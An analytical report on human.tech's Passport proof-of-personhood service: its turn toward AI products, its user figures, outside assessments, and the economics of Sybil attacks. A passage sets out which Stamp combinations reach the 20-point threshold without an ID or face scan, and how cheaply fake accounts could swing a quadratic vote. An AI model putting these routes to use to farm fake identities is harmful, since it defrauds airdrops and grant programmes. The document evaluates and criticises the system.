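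Anthropic identified the campaigns by other means, including network addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts. human.tech objected that Anthropic noticed only after the accounts had been used, although Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most often. This gives some support to stricter checks at sign-up, but Anthropic did not say that the new checks involve proof of personhood.

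### One product among several

Passport was soon no longer the centre of the company's pitch. human.tech's *Holonym Foundation Quarterly Update* (2026) for the first quarter presented the company as a way to keep humans in the loop of autonomous systems. Passport would identify the humans, and WaaP would keep them in control. In June the company released TAP, a tool unrelated to telling people from bots. The company wrote it so that AI agents could run much of its own business, according to human.tech's *Announcing TAP* (2026). An agent can use the company's email, cloud servers or bank account through TAP without seeing a password, but a designated employee must approve sensitive actions such as sending money.

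By about September 2026, the human.tech home page opened with an offer to help organisations "use AI effectively and safely". Passport came fourth in a list of five services, after automation, agents and wallets. An organisation that uses TAP already knows who its employees are, so this line of business has little need for Passport.

In the second quarter of 2026, Passport's new work was still mostly the traditional screening of donors for a quadratic funding round and wallets for an airdrop. The exception was Immunefi, a platform where researchers report software flaws for a reward. Since May, researchers have had to verify themselves with Passport or pay a one-time fee before they can submit a report, which protects Immunefi's reviewers from the floods of submissions that AI has made easy to produce. But researchers have to pass the check only once, and Passport does nothing to stop them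 from then sending in any number of AI-written reports.

The emphasis on AI has not visibly brought in many new users. human.tech counted over 2.1 million users in February 2025 and 2,184,101 verified accounts in June 2026. If both figures measure the same thing, Passport grew by at most 4% in those sixteen months. In the year or so before, it had grown from 1.25 million to over two million. World's count rose from 10.2 million to about 17.9 million by April 2026.

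However, the definitions may differ. In 2026 a "verified account" was one that had completed at least one check, whatever its score, so verifying a phone number was enough. human.tech did not define "users" in 2025, and in April 2026 it claimed more than 2.3 million users, which exceeds the number of verified accounts it reported in July. Its documentation claims "2M+ verified humans", but a count of accounts with at least one Stamp cannot support that claim.

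Existing customers and users seem to have stayed active. The number of credentials rose by about half, to 51.5 million, and the money distributed through programmes that used Passport rose from $225 million to $512 million. Some accounts are probably dormant, though nobody outside the company can say how many. The company's 2025 campaign, which gave people points for using Passport, had 68,800 verified participants, according to human.tech's *Holonym Foundation 2025 Wrapped*. That is about 3% of the accounts, but people could use Passport without joining the campaign.

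## Outside evidence on whether Passport stops AI-run accounts

When Holonym bought Passport, the trade press relied largely on the company's account. Biometric Update's *Holonym acquires Gitcoin Passport in proof-of-personhood expansion* adds the price, $10 million, and describes a service that lets people show they are not "a bot or AI agent". It attributes the comparison with Worldcoin to the company's announcement, takes El Damaty's comments from another outlet's interview, and reports no test of the service. TechRound made the comparison without attributing it to the company, writing that the deal left Worldcoin's benchmark "in the shade".

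Biometric Update's *Proof of personhood protocols jockey to establish networks of ‘verified humans’* is more sceptical, but about the whole industry, and it does not mention Passport. It points out that these companies assume everyone needs to prove their humanity, because their systems can't reach the necessary scale otherwise. Holonym appears only in a list of firms "warming up on the sidelines".

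El Damaty gave a much fuller account in DL Research's *Human.tech Co-Founder on solving the Sybil crisis*. The interview is labeled "DL Research Content", which leaves unclear whether human.tech paid for it. The interviewer uses the company's figures in the questions and never asks how often Passport catches AI-run accounts. Because El Damaty co-founded the company, the answers are most useful as evidence where they count against the product.

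The ethereum.org directory entry *Passport XYZ* says that Passport offers "lightweight sybil resistance" for airdrops, grants and governance. It does not mention AI or explain "lightweight", which could mean easy to add or not very strong. IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation group that works on privacy for institutions, describes Passport as combining weak signals into a score. It says that such signals, which include email addresses, are cheap but easy to forge at scale. It also explains that removing duplicates isn't enough, because even if a system reliably allows only one identity per email address, an attacker can create any number of addresses. Passport has the same problem with GitHub accounts. It can stop one account from counting twice, but if one program opens fifty accounts, each will count as new.

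### Buterin and the personhood credentials paper

human.tech's *Proof of Personhood Explained* (2026) claims stronger backing. According to the company, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, "endorsed" the approach of combining many signals, and a paper from MIT and OpenAI "reaches the same conclusion".

In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Buterin (2023) concluded that there is no ideal form of proof of personhood and recommended combining three: people vouching for each other, biometric checks on ordinary phones, and biometric checks on special hardware such as the Orb. He mentioned Gitcoin Passport once, as a service that used some early proof-of-personhood projects, but did not discuss Passport's practice of awarding points for GitHub accounts or wallet histories.

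Buterin also rated the security of face checks on ordinary devices against fake people as low, and thought they might work for only another year or two. In the long run, he hoped for a vouching network that starts from tens of millions of people with biometric IDs. In January 2026, Passport moved in the other direction by retiring its Stamp for BrightID, a vouching network, and raising the weight of its face check. Buterin also objected to opaque algorithms because they let an operator discriminate against users without anyone noticing. Passport's secret wallet model seems open to the same objection.

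Buterin (2025) gives human.tech more support in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, though he does not name Passport. He favours "pluralistic identity", in which no single issuer dominates. Stateless people can then identify themselves without a passport, and people with damaged eyes can do so without an iris scan. A government or employer that demands to see all of a person's accounts also can't be sure it has. El Damaty makes a related criticism of World, arguing that its permanent link between a person and an iris could shut someone out for good.

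But Buterin mainly objects to the rule of one identity per person, which Passport exists to help enforce. He thinks people need several identities to protect their privacy, and that the cost of N identities should be proportional to N², so ten would cost a hundred times as much as one. He bases this on voting. Someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes and also gains ten times as much from each vote, so their advantage grows with the square of their resources. A cost that rises only in proportion to the number of identities would not restrain them. The cost of buying fake Passports rises roughly in proportion to the number bought, or more slowly if the seller gives a bulk discount.

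The other paper gives the company less support. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. Two of the 32 authors are from MIT, both graduate students according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. The authors agree with human.tech that AI is making deception cheaper and more convincing, that CAPTCHAs are inadequate, and that full identity checks reveal too much. They also want several issuers, so that nobody has to depend on one. But they say they are not arguing for or against any particular design.

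Having several issuers also differs from adding up several signals, because in the paper's scheme a person picks an issuer they trust and its credential is sufficient by itself. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. Adler and colleagues list phone numbers, email addresses, selfie checks with an ID, and detection of unusual behaviour among existing defences that often fail against capable AI, exclude people or invade their privacy. Passport relies on several of these defences.

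Their scheme relies on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. An issuer therefore has to include an offline step, such as meeting the person or validating a physical document. Passport's check of the chip in a biometric passport comes close to meeting this requirement, but users can reach 20 points without it.

The paper also requires that services be unable to link a person's activity, even if they cooperate with each other and the issuer. human.tech says that Passport's architecture "maps directly" to these principles. But an ordinary Passport score is tied to a wallet address, so two projects that see the same address can tell they have the same user. The user can't avoid this by opening a second wallet, because each Stamp counts for only one wallet.

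### The price of a fake identity

Whether AI makes Sybil attacks more attractive depends on what it does to their costs. Suppose each fake account earns a reward R and costs c to get accepted, and the attacker also pays a fixed cost F for software and preparation. An attack with n accounts makes money if

n × (R − c) > F

Suppose a hypothetical airdrop pays $30 per account. If each fake identity costs $5 and preparation costs $10,000, an attacker makes $25 per account before preparation costs and needs more than 400 accounts to profit. If AI cuts those costs to $2 and $1,000, the attacker makes $28 per account and needs only 36 accounts.

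Nearly all of that change comes from the cheaper preparation. With cheaper preparation alone, the attacker would need 41 accounts, while with cheaper identities alone, the attacker would still need 358. In this example, AI matters mainly because it lets people without much money or skill run small attacks, which are also harder to find by looking for clusters. A project has little control over an attacker's software costs. It can make attacks of every size unprofitable only by raising the cost of an identity above the reward.

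A project using Passport needs to know how much a fake account costs an attacker. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) reports that there is no public figure for the cost of breaking any proof-of-personhood method. Companies learn the real numbers privately, from attacks on their own systems, and everyone else guesses. Passport sets its threshold at 20 points, but a project can't tell from that score whether a fake account costs $2 or $200.

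Porobov proposes an auction to find the price of forging a verified identity. A sponsor funds a pool and offers a small sum to anyone who has passed a given check and will destroy their verified identity, then gradually raises the offer. An honest user has little reason to give up an identity for a dollar, but a bot farmer will sell as soon as the offer exceeds the cost of making another. When many accounts accept at once, the current offer is the price of forgery. The auction would cover AI agents, forgers and hired people alike, because it measures only the cheapest way to pass the check.

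Porobov is promoting his own protocol, Upala, and he acknowledges that the price in his method depends on the size of the pool. Nobody would prepare an attack to win $10, but a pool of $1 million might pay for developing a new one. A project would therefore need a measurement at stakes similar to its own, repeated as AI improves.

*Concave is the New Linear*, a 2026 paper by Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues at Circle Research, shows how much an attacker can gain by using many wallets. It covers voting by crypto holders, including quadratic voting, where a wallet with w tokens gets √w votes. Splitting those tokens evenly over n wallets gives √(n × w) votes, so the same tokens get ten times as many votes in a hundred wallets as in one. In ten recent votes at Uniswap, a crypto exchange, an attacker would have needed on average about $300 million in tokens to match all the honest voters if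 each token carried one vote. Under quadratic voting, an attacker with enough wallets would have needed about $75,000.

Bennett and colleagues name Gitcoin Passport among the systems that could limit the number of wallets. They call such systems "necessary but not sufficient", because an attacker with millions to gain can farm Stamps or buy credentials. They did not test Passport or give a price for a passing score, but their formula allows a rough estimate. The cost of winning a vote grows with the square root of the cost per wallet, which is about $0.28 on their Uniswap figures. If each wallet also needed a fake Passport at a hypothetical $5, the attack would cost about $325,000, or about a thousandth of $300 million. However, the attacker would need about 31,000 fake Passports, and buying that many might drive up the price.

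### The cheapest 20 points

human.tech's answer to AI is that an attacker who defeats one check has not defeated the others. It calls Passport "arguably the most robust" system because several sources would have to fail at once before it stopped working completely.

This is a good argument about keeping the service running. If the Discord Stamp became worthless, Passport could drop it and honest users could collect other Stamps. But an attacker doesn't need to defeat every check. A fake Passport costs as much as the cheapest set of Stamps worth 20 points. If the threshold and the other weights stay the same, adding a new Stamp can make that set cheaper but never more expensive. Porobov argues that the costs of independent checks add up, but that holds only where an attacker has to pass all of them. A project can make the costs add up by requiring several Stamps, but this turns away people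 who lack one of them.

Under the published weights, one possible route is to combine Identity Staking, GitHub and Discord, which together give up to 21.332 points without an identity document or face scan. Software can run the GitHub and Discord accounts, and the main expense may be the staking deposit. If the attacker gets the deposit back, it costs less than its size suggests, because refundable deposits tie up money without spending it, as Bennett and colleagues point out.

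Another route uses a single identity document. The Government ID Stamp gives 16.026 points, and Proof of Clean Hands, which checks an ID against sanctions lists, gives 3. A phone number brings the total to 20.547. Passport counts the first two as separate evidence, although one stolen or borrowed document might provide both. human.tech writes that such a system is only as good as the diversity and independence of its sources, and that weak signals lower the cost of forgery.

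Passport's changes to its weights give some idea of which checks attackers have weakened. Passport's *Stamp Re-weight* (December 2024) reports increasingly sophisticated Sybils and cuts the points for identity checks by the crypto exchanges Coinbase and Binance. Passport had added several high-scoring identity Stamps, which made it easier for Sybils to pass with multiple accounts. Presumably one person could use a Coinbase check for one wallet and a Binance check for another. Buterin would regard a few such identities per person as desirable, but Passport treated them as a weakness. The two Stamps had also caused 80% of recent support requests, so fraud was not the only reason for the cut.

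In the same notice, Passport writes that another company, OpenBlock, had recently ranked Passport's Sybil detection models "best-in-class". Passport does not say there which other models OpenBlock compared, how many mistakes each made, or whether AI ran any of the wallets.

Passport's *Stamp re-weight* (2026) describes the changes made in January 2026. Passport admits that "some Stamps are easy for humans and also easy for Sybils" and that the line between human behaviour and automation is becoming less clear. It tightened the conditions for the Discord Stamp and raised its value from 0.516 to 2.8 points. It also added Steam, arguing that a gaming history is hard to fabricate at scale. Passport offers no evidence that this is true of software that can play games, though it may be true of a person maintaining a hundred accounts.

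Passport made some changes for reasons other than catching Sybils. It retired BrightID because few people used it and verification kept failing. It tripled the weight of Proof of Clean Hands because of its importance for legal compliance, which has no obvious bearing on whether a user is unique. In both revisions, existing users kept their old points until the Stamps expired, so an attacker who had already collected a weak Stamp could keep using it for up to 90 days.

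### Real people for hire

El Damaty told DL Research about an attack that did not need AI. He said human.tech had found organised farms in Laos, Vietnam and Bangladesh. At a warehouse in Bangladesh, he said, people waited in a long queue to hand their identity documents to one operator, who verified them one after another. He called it "a literal production line for Sybil addresses", but gave no date or number of accounts and did not say whether Passport had blocked them.

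If the documents were genuine, better deepfake detection would not have helped. Everyone in the queue was human, and each may have had only one Passport. An ID and a face check are enough to pass, so each person might need to come only once. Buterin had noted in 2023 that neither Worldcoin nor Proof of Humanity was seeing many deepfake attacks, because hiring low-wage workers to sign up was cheap and easy.

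One remedy he suggested is to let people register again, which cancels the ID they sold and makes buyers wary. Passport's protection against duplicates hinders this, because after a sale the buyer owns the wallet that holds the Stamps.

Idena tried a different remedy, locking 20% of each account's earnings as a stake that the holder could withdraw only by giving up the account's verified status. Someone who sold an account could therefore take the stake and leave the buyer with nothing. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that Idena suppressed the trade in accounts, but puppeteers got around this by having people keep verifying for them. The 23 entities that came to dominate the network made up less than 0.6% of its entities, and the largest three controlled about 19% of accounts. Two of the three authors hold Idena's tokens, so they had a financial interest in the network whose failure they documented.

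Porobov estimates that such an arrangement costs roughly $20 a month per account. Idena's recruits had to return every one to three weeks. With Passport, an operator would need each person far less often, because Stamps last 90 days and a Human ID verification lasts a year. Between checks, AI could run the wallets and give each a different pattern of activity.

El Damaty's general reply is that no check is certain. He says Passport helps developers make an informed guess about whether a user is human, and they should choose a threshold to suit the stakes. Paying everyone a basic income requires strong protection against farms, he said, while a social media app should never demand biometrics just to open an account. This approach is sensible, and fairer to users than one strict rule for every purpose. But to follow it, a project needs to know how much it costs to fake a passing score, and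 hiring someone in a queue may cost quite a different amount from forging a document.

Estimates of the damage vary widely too. El Damaty said organised farmers had taken tens of billions of dollars from airdrops. In February 2026, human.tech put losses from Sybil-farmed distributions at hundreds of millions of dollars.

His account of the warehouse also raises a privacy question. In August 2025, human.tech wrote that neither Human Passport nor Human ID stores any personally identifying data used in verification. But El Damaty said that when a document check fails, "we retain session data for three days" for troubleshooting. He said this data revealed the queue and the operator, so it must have contained more than an error code. Perhaps the outside verification company holds the data, or human.tech does not count temporary storage, but its statement included neither exception. If every document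 had passed, the usual deletion after a successful check would have removed this evidence of the farm.
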